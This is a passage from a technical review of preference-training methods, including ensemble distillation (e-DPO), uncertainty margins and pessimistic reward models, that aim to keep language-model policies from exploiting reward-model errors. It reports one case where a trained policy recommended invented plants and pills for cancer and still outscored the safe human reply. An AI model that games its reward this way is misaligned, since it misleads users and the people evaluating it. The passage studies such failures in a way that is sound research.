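With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates. The penalty raised the peak to 82.6% and prevented most of the decline. When the predictor had to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of the representations, final accuracy on GSM8K did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty strength. A more powerful predictor reproduced the representations more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because it also predicted unusual responses well.

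The last column shows selection by novelty alone, which ignores the reward and returns the most typical response. This works best on the two harder benchmarks, but that is stronger evidence that the reward model was bad there than that the penalty detects its errors well. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty demoted a long wrong answer that had ignored the required format, so it may partly act as a check on formatting.

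Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only for selecting responses, but the adjusted reward can also be used as a distillation target. Like the response-level rules for ensembles, it gives each response one fixed score that can replace $r$ in the d-DPO loss. If two equally likely responses have original scores of 2 and 0 and penalties of 1.5 and 0.2, the target gap falls from 2 to 0.7. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the first response falls from 0.88 to 0.67.

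The penalty may work less well in distillation than in best-of-$n$ selection. Distillation copies the size of every gap between adjusted scores, while selection uses only their ranking, so an error in $c$ matters more in distillation. The penalty also has little effect on a pair whose responses are equally novel, and preference pairs often consist of two typical responses. Finally, distillation applies the penalty only to responses in the training pairs, whereas best-of-$n$ selection applies it to every response the system could return. A developer using distillation would therefore have to add unusual responses to the pairs or rely on the forward KL penalty to keep the model from assigning probability to such responses.

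A novelty penalty might also fail to catch the errors that ensembles miss. In the dialogue experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues, the problem was that half of the outputs became lists. If the starting policy already wrote some lists, a predictor trained on its samples would score each one as familiar, and the penalty would do little to stop their share from growing.

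## What ensemble distillation gained over DPO in experiments

The main evidence that e-DPO improves on DPO comes from one experiment by Fisch and colleagues. They built preference datasets with a known length bias and compared policies trained on each dataset with six methods. They also ran a smaller comparison on chat data with no added bias.

### How the length-bias experiment worked

The experiments used TL;DR, a task in which a model summarises a Reddit post. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on the task's human comparisons and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle also scored the trained policies, so it plays the same role as the gold models in the overoptimization studies.

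The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens. From the relabelled data, Fisch and colleagues drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every label in these sets agrees with the oracle, and only the selection of pairs differs. In the 20% set, the better summary is usually the shorter one, so a model can fit most of the labels by rewarding brevity, even though the oracle prefers longer summaries more often than not.

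They trained policies with these six methods on each set:

| Method | What the policy learns from | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels | No |
| IPO | Labels, with the same target gap for every pair | No |
| p-DPO | Labels | Yes |
| d-DPO | One reward model | No |
| dp-DPO | One reward model | Yes |
| e-DPO | Five reward models | Yes |

Fisch and colleagues trained the single reward model on the whole set. For e-DPO, they drew five subsets from it, with the longer summary winning in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of pairs, and trained one reward model on each. The five models should differ in how much they reward length.

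Fisch and colleagues do not give the subset sizes, but we can calculate the maximum size of each, assuming every pair has a longer and a shorter summary.

| Longer summary wins in the full set | Subset at 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 50% | 18,750 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 18,750 |
| 80% | 7,500 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

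Each reward model trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 pairs, which is about 6 passes through 30,000 pairs but 26 passes through 7,500. The ensemble member whose bias is most opposed to the training set may therefore also have seen the fewest different pairs and overfitted them most.

All reward models and policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family. Fisch and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on human-written summaries to get the reference policy, then ran preference training for 10,000 steps on batches of 16 pairs. They tried seven values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100 for the DPO variants and seven values of $\tau$ for IPO, and used a validation set to choose which setting and which point in training to keep. DPO therefore benefited from early stopping, which prevents some of the overfitting described earlier, so any gain over it is a gain over a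 fairly well-tuned baseline.

The ensemble added a moderate amount of compute. Fisch and colleagues report about 0.1 training steps per second, using 32 TPU v3 chips for a policy and 16 for a reward model. That works out to about 890 chip-hours for one policy run and 670 for all five reward models. The same five models are reused for every value of $\beta$, so they add about 11% to the compute for a sweep of seven policies.

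### Which method won at each length bias

A policy's score is the average oracle reward of its summaries on test prompts. The reference policy scored about −1, and preference training improved the score considerably at every length share. Fisch and colleagues plot the scores but do not give exact values, so the evidence consists of rankings and significance tests.

| Longer summary wins in training | Highest score | Reported tests |
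|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | e-DPO, in general | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO each beat DPO and IPO, $p < 0.01$ |
| 60% | None claimed | None reported |
| 70% and 80% | d-DPO | d-DPO beats DPO and IPO, $p < 0.01$ |

The training sets in which the longer summary is rarely preferred are harder because the oracle favours long summaries. e-DPO did best on these sets, generally ahead of every method that used a single reward model. The 60% set is closest to the relabelled data, where the longer summary is preferred in 61% of pairs, and is the only set for which the paper claims no winner. In the first version of the paper, Fisch and colleagues wrote that their methods performed similarly to DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

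The significance tests account for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs. Fisch and colleagues say the results were fairly robust to the random seed in pilot studies, but that cost kept them from checking this for all methods and settings. For distillation itself, the number of datasets makes up for much of this gap. d-DPO beat both DPO and IPO on six of the seven datasets. If the three methods differed only by luck, d-DPO would come first on six given datasets about once in 729 attempts, though the true probability is somewhat higher because the datasets overlap. The evidence that e-DPO beats the methods with one reward model is weaker, because this held "generally" and Fisch and colleagues report no test of it.

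The tuning also used information that a developer might not have. Fisch and colleagues judged the validation results by oracle reward, separately for each length share, and the best $\beta$ differed between shares. It tended to be smaller when longer summaries won more often, plausibly because moving far from the reference helps when the data and the oracle agree about length and hurts when they disagree. A developer with biased data and no oracle could not tell whether the two agreed. All six methods were tuned this way, so the comparison is fair, but each might do worse in practice.

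### What distillation, the penalty and the ensemble each contributed

Distillation has the clearest effect. Replacing the labels with the scores of one reward model, trained on the same biased pairs, raised the oracle reward whichever way the bias ran. d-DPO also beat IPO, which avoids DPO's infinite optimum too, so a finite target alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain may come from the reward model giving each pair its own target, or from an explicit reward model generalising better from the same data, as the experiments of Razin and colleagues on chat data suggest. The results don't separate these two explanations.

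The forward KL penalty added little to the scores. When longer summaries were preferred, d-DPO did better than dp-DPO. p-DPO did no better than the distillation methods, which Fisch and colleagues take as a sign that the distillation loss itself is important. They do not report a test of p-DPO against DPO.

The penalty did affect the policy as intended. Fisch and colleagues tracked training for 5,000 steps on the 40% set, with $\beta = 1$ for DPO and p-DPO and $\beta = 0.01$ for d-DPO and dp-DPO. With the penalty, the forward KL from the reference rose less, and the probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries fell less. They computed the penalty on samples from the reference policy, which had given slightly better results in early experiments than computing it on the summaries in the preference data. The effect on the probabilities of those summaries was therefore indirect, and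 it was smaller than the effect on the KL.

One reason for the small effect on scores may be that $\gamma$ stayed small even after rising gradually during training. Fisch and colleagues later found that a constant $\gamma$ worked about as well for e-DPO, but both schedules include some penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how e-DPO would do with $\gamma = 0$. Another reason may be that early stopping already limits the drift that the penalty is meant to reduce.

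dp-DPO and e-DPO both use the penalty, so the difference between them is the effect of the ensemble. It was positive when shorter summaries won. But going from dp-DPO to e-DPO changes several things at once. The policy learns from five models, those models trained on subsets with different length shares, and the loss uses whichever model is closest to the policy in each batch. Fisch and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these changes.

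The most important missing comparison is distillation from the plain average of the same five reward models, with the d-DPO loss and without taking the minimum. If this did as well as e-DPO, the gain would come from having varied reward models, and pessimism would have added nothing. A second useful control would be to train five reward models on random subsets of the same sizes, which would show whether the deliberate variation in length matters.

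### Why the policy followed members with the opposite bias

The ensemble member that best matched the e-DPO policy varied between training examples. Fisch and colleagues found that when the training data favoured short summaries, the best match was often a member trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. They argue that following such members helps most when the training data favour short summaries, because the oracle doesn't share that bias.

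A toy calculation, which does not appear in the paper, reproduces this pattern and suggests a more mechanical reason for it. Suppose that a summary is either good or bad and either long or short, and that the reference gives each of the four kinds a probability of one quarter. Every reward model scores a good summary 1 higher than a bad one and adds a bonus $\ell$ for length. For a member trained with a length share of $b$, let the bonus be

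$$\ell = \log\frac{b}{1-b},$$

which is the reward gap at which a longer summary beats an equally good shorter one a fraction $b$ of the time. The five members then have bonuses of −1.39, −0.41, 0, 0.41 and 1.39. The oracle, with its share of 61%, has a bonus of 0.45. In every training pair, a good summary beats a bad one of the other length, and the winner is the longer one in a fraction $q$ of pairs.

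As before, e-DPO starts by following the member whose gaps have the smallest mean square. A member's gap is $1+\ell$ when the longer summary wins and $1-\ell$ when the shorter one does. Its mean square is

$$q(1+\ell)^2+(1-q)(1-\ell)^2 = 1+\ell^2+2\ell(2q-1),$$

which is smallest at $\ell = 1-2q$. That value is positive when shorter summaries usually win and negative when longer ones do, so the loss favours a bias opposite to that of the data. The reason is that such a bias partly cancels the quality gap on most of the pairs and makes the member's scores flatter. For $q = 0.2$, the mean squares of the five members are 4.59, 1.65, 1.00, 0.68 and 1.26, and the policy follows the member with a share of 60%. For $q = 0.8$ it follows the member with a share of 40%.

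If each policy reproduces the reward it follows, at $\beta = 1$, it writes a good summary 73% of the time and a long one a fraction $b$ of the time. Its gain over the reference under the oracle is $0.231 + 0.447\,(b-0.5)$.

| Longer summary wins in training | d-DPO | e-DPO | Plain average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

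The toy model gives the same ranking as the experiment, with e-DPO ahead of d-DPO when short summaries win and behind it when long ones win. It leaves out the KL penalty, sampling noise and overfitting, so this agreement doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. But it accounts for both results, whereas the explanation from Fisch and colleagues mainly covers the case where e-DPO is ahead. In the toy model at 20%, distilling the plain average recovers three quarters of e-DPO's advantage over d-DPO, which indicates what the missing comparison might show.

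The record of matches is weaker evidence than it looks. In the toy with $q = 0.2$, the shorter summary wins in 80% of pairs, and on those pairs the five members have gaps of 2.39, 1.41, 1.00, 0.59 and −0.39. The last of these, which is closest to zero, belongs to the member trained with a share of 80%. An untrained policy has a gap of about zero, so it would match the member with the opposite bias on 80% of the pairs. Fisch and colleagues recorded the matches throughout training, so at least the early steps would contribute to the pattern even if the matching had no effect on the final policy.

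Differences in training data could add to the effect. The member with the most opposed bias trained on at most a quarter of the pairs in the 20% set, and reward models usually give smaller reward gaps on pairs they haven't seen. The policy might then follow that member partly because its gaps on these pairs are smaller.

### Gains on chat data without an added bias

For the published version of the paper, Fisch and colleagues added an experiment on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, which contains human comparisons of chat responses. They trained on the data without changing the balance of response lengths, and used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare responses from two policies. In the table, SFT is the fine-tuned starting policy.

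| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against SFT | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| d-DPO against SFT | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| e-DPO against SFT | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Fisch and colleagues call the gains over DPO modest. When the judge compared d-DPO and DPO directly, they tied exactly. e-DPO beat DPO by 2.8 points, winning 51.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. Against the starting policy, e-DPO's win rate was 0.2 points higher than d-DPO's, so by this measure distilling from an ensemble was barely better than distilling from a single reward model.

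Even the 2.8-point difference could be due to chance. Fisch and colleagues give no confidence interval and do not state how many comparisons the judge made. With $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the win and loss rates is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. That is 3.1 points for 1,000 comparisons, and a 2.8-point difference would need about 4,700 comparisons to be significant at the 5% level. This calculation ignores differences between training runs.

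One advantage of this experiment over the summarisation results is that the judge didn't supply the training labels. Its implications for pessimism are less clear, because Fisch and colleagues do not describe how they built the ensemble for this dataset. "Unbiased" means only that nobody added a bias to the data, which may still contain some. If the annotators and the judge both favour long answers, the comparison would not reveal it.

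### An ensemble built around a known bias

The strongest objection to the summarisation result is that Fisch and colleagues knew what was wrong with the data. They had added a length bias, and they built an ensemble whose members differed in exactly that bias. A developer who knows this much has simpler options that work with ordinary DPO, such as training on a balanced subset, which for the 20% set could contain 12,000 pairs, or weighting all 30,000 pairs. If each pair won by the longer summary counts 3.05 times and each of the others 0.49 times, longer summaries win 61% of the weighted total, as in the original data. With these uneven weights, the 30,000 pairs carry about as much information as 14,600 equally weighted ones. The experiment includes neither method as a baseline.

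Unlike reweighting, e-DPO does not require the developer to know the correct share. Fisch and colleagues used the same five shares for all seven training sets, whatever the direction or size of their bias. The developer has to suspect that length matters but need not know which way the data are skewed. In the toy calculation, however, e-DPO moves away from whatever bias the data have, even when that bias agrees with the oracle. At 80%, this made e-DPO worse than d-DPO.

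Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble that needs no knowledge of the bias. Its members were checkpoints from different points in the training of one reward model, and it gave no gain. They report this in a footnote without numbers. The result is what one would expect if the checkpoints mostly rank responses alike and differ in the size of their reward gaps. Suppose that a checkpoint's reward is $c\,r$, where $r$ is the final reward and $c$ is a positive number. Its best policy is

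$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{c\,r/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for $r$ itself with a weight of $\beta/c$. An ensemble of such members therefore gives the policy nothing that a search over $\beta$ doesn't already provide, and Fisch and colleagues had run that search.

The ensembles that developers usually build fall between these two extremes. Their members differ in their fine-tuning or pretraining seeds, and Fisch and colleagues do not report e-DPO results for either kind. Changing the seed doesn't remove a bias in the labels, so such an ensemble would probably help less against a length bias than the one they designed. It might help more against random errors in the labels, which their experiment doesn't include.

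### A judge that prefers long summaries

The oracle was trained on human annotations and tends to give higher scores to longer summaries, so a method can raise a policy's score by making its summaries longer, even if they are no better in other ways. Fisch and colleagues do not report the length of the policies' summaries, so it is unclear how much of e-DPO's lead comes from length.

The toy calculation suggests that the oracle's length preference could explain a large part of e-DPO's advantage on the sets with short winners. In the toy, e-DPO wins on those sets because the oracle favours longer summaries while the training data favour shorter ones. If the oracle had the same preference for good summaries but favoured short ones by 0.45, the gains in the 20% row would be 0.37 for d-DPO and 0.19 for e-DPO. This reverses their order with the same training pairs and reward models. Comparing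 summaries of equal length, or having people judge the summaries, could test for this effect in the experiment.

The oracle may also favour distillation because it resembles the reward model that teaches d-DPO. Fisch and colleagues state that all of their reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, which presumably includes the oracle. The reward model would then have the same form and pretraining as the oracle, so it could imitate the oracle more easily than it could imitate human annotators, and it might even share some of the oracle's errors. DPO has to express the same preferences through a language model's probabilities, and its disadvantage would shrink if humans did the scoring. The exact tie between d-DPO and DPO on the Helpfulness data, where a different model did the scoring, is consistent with this, but the lack of an added bias in that data could also explain it.

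### Larger and newer models

PaLM 2 XS is a small model from 2023, and several generations of models have followed it. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models' implicit rewards follow response length more closely, so a length bias may mislead DPO unusually easily at this scale, and the advantage of distillation could shrink with a larger policy.

The experiment also didn't use a reward model larger than the policy or extra unlabelled responses for it to score, both of which might increase the advantage of distillation. A developer today would probably use both, so the results may understate what distillation can do. The results give little evidence about how much an ensemble would help in that case, since a better single reward model leaves fewer errors for an ensemble to correct.

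A brief search found no independent replication of the e-DPO experiments and no test of e-DPO on a newer model. The closest result concerns a single reward model. *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, 2025) compares DPO with REBEL, which, like e-DPO, fits reward differences with a squared loss. It reports that REBEL achieved twice the reward margin of DPO with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's chat comparisons.

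That result only weakly supports distillation on a second model family. Hasanaliyev and colleagues recommend the method for developers who have a good reward model trained on a large preference dataset. Such a reward model provides information that DPO doesn't get from its own pairs. If the reward model that set the targets also measured the margin, REBEL also had the advantage of training directly on the test score. The comparison includes no ensemble or pessimism, and Pythia is no newer than PaLM 2.

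## Lowering the reward target where it is uncertain

e-DPO handles uncertainty by choosing among several reward models. A developer can instead keep one reward estimate and lower it for each response according to how uncertain it is, as the variance rule and the novelty penalty do. Distillation can use the lowered reward as its target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that the lowered reward also fits into the DPO loss itself. Only the uncertainties then have to come from outside, because the policy's implicit reward takes the place of the reward scores.

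### From a lowered reward to a margin

Let $u(x,y)\ge 0$ be the uncertainty of a response's reward. With $r-u$ in place of $r$, the standard objective has the solution

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-u(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + u(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The preference labels describe $r$, not the lowered reward, so this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The $Z$ term cancels as before, and the uncertainties remain as a margin for each pair:

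$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(g_\pi + m)\big], \qquad m = u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l).$$

Suppose 88% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, which corresponds to an estimated reward gap of 2. The loss is then lowest when the policy's implicit gap $g_\pi$ equals $2-m$.

| Uncertainty of preferred response | Uncertainty of rejected response | Margin | Trained gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
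| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The margin therefore penalises only differences in uncertainty. When both responses are equally uncertain, the policy trains as if the reward were known exactly. When the rejected response is more uncertain, the policy separates the two by more than the annotators' choices justify.

The second row is consistent with the objective. Lowering both rewards by 1 should leave the gap between them unchanged and move probability to other responses whose rewards are better known. For example, suppose A and B have rewards of 2 and 0, each with an uncertainty of 1, and C has a reward of 0 with no uncertainty. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the penalty lowers A's probability from 0.79 to 0.67 and raises C's from 0.11 to 0.24, while the gap between A and B stays at 2. The loss on the pair of A and B does not involve C, so the policy learns this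 shift only if other pairs include C.

Estimating uncertainty separately for each response also hides whether reward models disagree about the pair. Suppose one model scores the two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and −1. Each response has a mean-based uncertainty of 1, but both models give a gap of 2. Their scores differ only by a constant, which comparisons can't determine. If the scores are instead (3, −1) and (1, 1), the means and uncertainties are the same, but the gaps are 4 and 0. The margin is zero in both cases, although the models agree on the gap only in the first.

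The margin also does not solve the problem of pairs labelled once. The loss $-\log\sigma(g_\pi+0.8)$ still has no minimum, so the gap grows without limit. The margin affects the final policy when something else stops the growth. With the forward KL penalty at $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the single-pair calculation by Fisch and colleagues gave an optimum of 2.94, and a margin of 0.8 lowers it to 2.14.

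### What the penalty guarantees

Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for the lowered reward. Suppose that the estimated reward $\hat r$ is within $u$ of the true reward on every response. Then $\hat r-u$ never exceeds the true reward and falls short of it by at most $2u$. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true reward minus $\beta$ times its reverse KL, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the lowered reward. For any other policy $\pi$,

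$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)].$$

The bound depends on how uncertain the estimate is about $\pi$'s responses, and no longer on how much it might overrate $\hat\pi$'s responses. So $\hat\pi$ nearly matches a good policy if the data cover that policy's responses well.

The condition on $u$ is hard to satisfy. Xiong and colleagues construct a suitable $u$ for rewards that are linear in known features. It is large when a response differs from the reference's average response in ways that the two responses in a labelled pair rarely differ from each other. For neural networks, they call uncertainty estimation an open problem and point to ensembles as a heuristic. They ran experiments on collecting new comparisons during training, but not on the margin loss.

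They also analyse a penalty on the policy's average features instead of on each response. It has a tighter bound and, like relative pessimism, never does worse than the reference. But it doesn't reduce to a fixed reward for each response, so it doesn't produce a margin.

### Schemes that aim to shrink the gradient

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) proposes shrinking the DPO gradient on uncertain pairs. The gradient's weight, $\sigma(-g_\pi)$, is largest on pairs that the policy ranks against the label. A reasonable policy will rank a mislabeled pair against its label, so DPO gives some of its largest weights to mislabeled pairs. The proposed schemes assume a reward model that gives each response a mean score $\bar r$ and a standard deviation $u$.

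Houliston and colleagues' simplest scheme is the difference margin above, which they derive in the same way. To stop the two uncertainties from cancelling, they also consider a sum, $m = u_w+u_l$. It comes from the softmax-margin loss, a classification loss that subtracts a penalty from the gap so that training concentrates on examples with large penalties, but they reverse the sign so that training gives those examples less weight. They treat the sum as the uncertainty of the reward gap, but if the two errors are independent, that uncertainty is $\sqrt{u_w^2+u_l^2}$, or 1.41 instead of 2 when both are 1. The sum also doesn't correspond to any lowered reward, because the same response would need a lower reward in the pairs it wins and a higher one in the pairs it loses.

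A third margin is the probability that the rejected response is really the better one, assuming independent normal scores:

$$m = 1-\Phi\big((\bar r_w-\bar r_l)/v\big), \qquad v^2 = u_w^2+u_l^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Their main method multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with uncertainty. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r\,e^{-u/\tau}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. Solving for $r$ as before gives $r = e^{u/\tau}\big(\hat r_\pi+\beta\log Z\big)$, where $\hat r_\pi$ is the implicit reward. The two $Z$ terms now have different factors and don't cancel, so Houliston and colleagues assume that $\log Z$ is close to zero and drop it:

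$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(e^{u_w/\tau}\,\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-e^{u_l/\tau}\,\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The table shows each scheme's effect on the gradient at $\beta=1$, relative to the gradient of the log probability ratio. Both responses have an uncertainty of 1, and $\tau$ is set so that the multiplicative factor is 1.3. The implicit rewards are −1 and 1, in either order, and the reward model's mean scores agree with them.

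| Scheme | Mislabelled pair, gap of −2 | Correctly labelled pair, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Difference margin | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sum margin | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability margin | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Multiplication | 1.21 | 0.09 |

The sum margin reduces the weight of the mislabelled pair by 43%, but it reduces the weight of an equally uncertain correct pair by 85%. An additive margin has the least effect where the policy disagrees most strongly with the label. At a gap of −6, the sum margin lowers the weight only from 0.998 to 0.982.

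Multiplication increases the weight of the mislabelled pair by 37%. The factor $e^{u/\tau}$ is above 1 and multiplies the gradient directly, so the gradient shrinks only once the policy prefers the labelled winner by a large enough gap, about 1.1 here. Houliston and colleagues describe the factor as attenuating updates, but it does so only for pairs past that point. The scheme does shrink the final gap when annotators are divided. In the example with 88% agreement, it trains the policy to a gap of $2/1.3 = 1.54$, while the difference margin leaves it at 2.

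Multiplying rewards by a factor below 1 also has the drawback of raising negative rewards, because it moves them towards zero. A factor of 0.77, for example, raises an uncertain response's reward from −2 to −1.54. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so whether uncertainty raises or lowers a response's reward depends on an arbitrary constant.

None of these schemes corrects a wrong label. If the reward model ranks the mislabelled pair correctly, with a gap of −2, distillation trains the policy to match that gap, whereas the additive schemes at most slow the policy's progress towards the wrong answer.

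### Margins that depend on preference strength

Other margins represent how strong a preference is. SimPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts a fixed margin from the gap, which makes the policy separate the responses further. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adapts that margin to each pair's reward gap and treats a small gap as a sign of high uncertainty. It relates this to label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with a lower probability.

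The newest version, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), also divides by a learned scale $s(x)$ for each prompt. One of its two objectives uses $\sigma\big((g_\pi-m)/s\big)$, where $m$ grows with preference strength. With $m=0$ and $s=2$, the gradient weight on the mislabelled pair above falls from 0.88 to 0.37, a larger reduction than with any scheme in the table.

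Dividing by $s$ isn't pessimistic, however, because it can widen the reward gap the policy is trained to match. If 88% of annotators prefer one response despite a noise scale of 2, the implied gap is 4, which is wider than under DPO. Without margins, the data couldn't determine $s$, because doubling both the scale and the gap leaves every probability unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues prove a condition under which known margins determine the scale. They tested the method on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, with a Skywork reward model as the judge.

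### The GPT-2 experiment

Houliston and colleagues tested their schemes on Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 training pairs of chat responses. They trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a random 90% of the pairs, and measured uncertainty as the spread of the models' scores. They fine-tuned the policy, GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), on the preferred responses and then trained it for one pass through the data with DPO or a penalised loss. They chose $\beta=0.6$ after a wide search for good DPO settings, and reused those settings for the other schemes.

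They set the strength of each penalty at 10%, 30% or 50% of the policy's mean implicit reward and updated the scaling during training. For the additive schemes, however, the printed formula gives one minus that share. Its result also takes the sign of the mean implicit reward, which is often negative because DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both responses. A negative result would turn the penalty into a bonus unless the code corrects for this.

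The five reward models then scored the policies' responses to 500 test prompts. A second test used the 50 prompts whose dataset responses had the highest summed uncertainty.

| Scheme | All prompts, 10% | 30% | 50% | Most uncertain prompts, 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference margin | −0.005 | 0.021 | −0.015 | −0.300 | −0.292 | −0.086 |
| Sum margin | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.028 | −0.559 | −0.349 | −0.289 |
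| Multiplication | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.097 | −0.069 | −0.083 | −0.222 |

Plain DPO scored −0.001 across all prompts and −0.271 on the uncertain ones. Multiplication beat it in every column, and the difference margin did about as well as DPO across all prompts. Multiplication and the sum margin also beat DPO at each of several sampling temperatures in a further test.

DPO was a weak baseline here. The fine-tuned starting policy scored −0.026 and the human-preferred responses scored 0.306. DPO closed about 8% of that gap, while multiplication at 30% closed about 38%. On the uncertain prompts, DPO scored slightly below the starting policy.

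Results probably differ more between training runs than the stated standard errors suggest. These errors are all close to 0.01, which would make the gain from multiplication highly significant, but they are about as large for 50 prompts as for 500. The results on the uncertain prompts are also erratic. Between 30% and 50%, the difference margin gains 0.2, while multiplication loses 0.14.

A more serious problem is that the reward models that supplied the uncertainties also scored the outputs. For a prompt about which herbs can cure cancer, the human-preferred reply, which warns against using herbs, scored 0.65. The reply from a policy trained with the difference margin scored 3.13. It recommended essential oils, "Vyvanse pills" and a list of plants, some of them invented.

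### Whether a spread of 0.039 carries information

The ensemble ranked 66% of test pairs correctly, and the standard deviation between its members averaged 0.039. Houliston and colleagues calculated this after converting each pair's two scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the standard deviation is necessarily the same for both responses, and their table gives 0.0391 for each. A difference margin built from these standard deviations would be zero on every pair, which would make the method plain DPO. They do not say whether training used these standard deviations or those of the raw scores.

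Raw scores vary more. For the herb prompt, the spread is 0.249 for the preferred reply and 0.246 for the rejected one. Even so, the margin before rescaling would be only 0.003, compared with a reward gap of 0.15.

A small spread can still be useful, because a developer can rescale it, but it has to vary between pairs in a way that tracks errors. If it were the same for every response, multiplication would be exactly DPO with a larger $\beta$ (0.78 at 30% strength). A change in $\beta$ alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the DPO search covered 0.6 and 1, and 0.6 did best.

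There is some evidence that the spread is a useful signal. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was 0.07, compared with 0.46 on all prompts, so the spread picks out pairs that the reward models can barely separate. But a single reward model would also identify these pairs, because it would give them a gap near zero.

The ensemble's spread is poorly suited to finding wrong labels. A probability spread of 0.039 near 50% corresponds to a spread of about 0.16 in the reward gap, so the five models usually rank a pair the same way unless it is close to a tie. Yet they disagree with the human label on one pair in three, and their spread probably reveals few of these errors because any two members share about 90% of their training pairs. Houliston and colleagues do not report whether the ensemble misranks uncertain pairs more often, which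 would test this directly.

### Estimating uncertainty without a reward model

The need for five reward models removes much of DPO's simplicity, so Houliston and colleagues also propose taking the uncertainty from the policy. They suggest using the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads probability over many different responses. To estimate it, a developer samples $N$ responses $y^1,\dots,y^N$ to a prompt and averages their log probabilities. After subtracting a baseline $B$, the average over the dataset, a sigmoid turns the result into a margin between 0 and 1:

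$$m = \sigma\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(y^n\mid x)-B\Big).$$

Entropy is the negative of the average log probability, but this formula lacks the minus sign. As printed, the margin is largest where the policy is most certain, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

Even with the sign corrected, entropy may not measure uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem has high entropy because it has many good answers, but annotators may still agree about which of two poems is better. Entropy also tends to grow with response length. It is a property of the prompt and is the same for both responses, so it would cancel in a difference margin and can only serve as a single margin for the pair. Estimating it for the current policy would also require new samples during training, which DPO was designed to avoid. Houliston and colleagues mention Bayesian fine-tuning of the policy as another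 source of uncertainty. They tested none of these proposals.

### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

Instead of estimating uncertainty and subtracting it, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model itself to give cautious scores. Their method, PET, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs in the usual way. It then fine-tunes that model to minimise

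$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs and $w$ its weight. The policy $\pi_r$ draws 64 responses from the fine-tuned starting model and returns the one that $r$ scores highest.

At each step, the method samples these responses, lowers the reward of the highest-scoring one and raises that of a response from the reference. The Bradley-Terry loss penalizes changes that contradict the annotators, so a response keeps a high score only if the preference data support it. The objective is close to that of Liu and colleagues, but without the KL penalty. Best-of-64 selection is already the best policy of its kind for the current reward, so the method needs no separate policy training at this stage.

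Xu and colleagues then used PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on the TL;DR summarisation task, with and without the KL penalty. They had a Qwen model compare the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL from reference | Win rate without penalty | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
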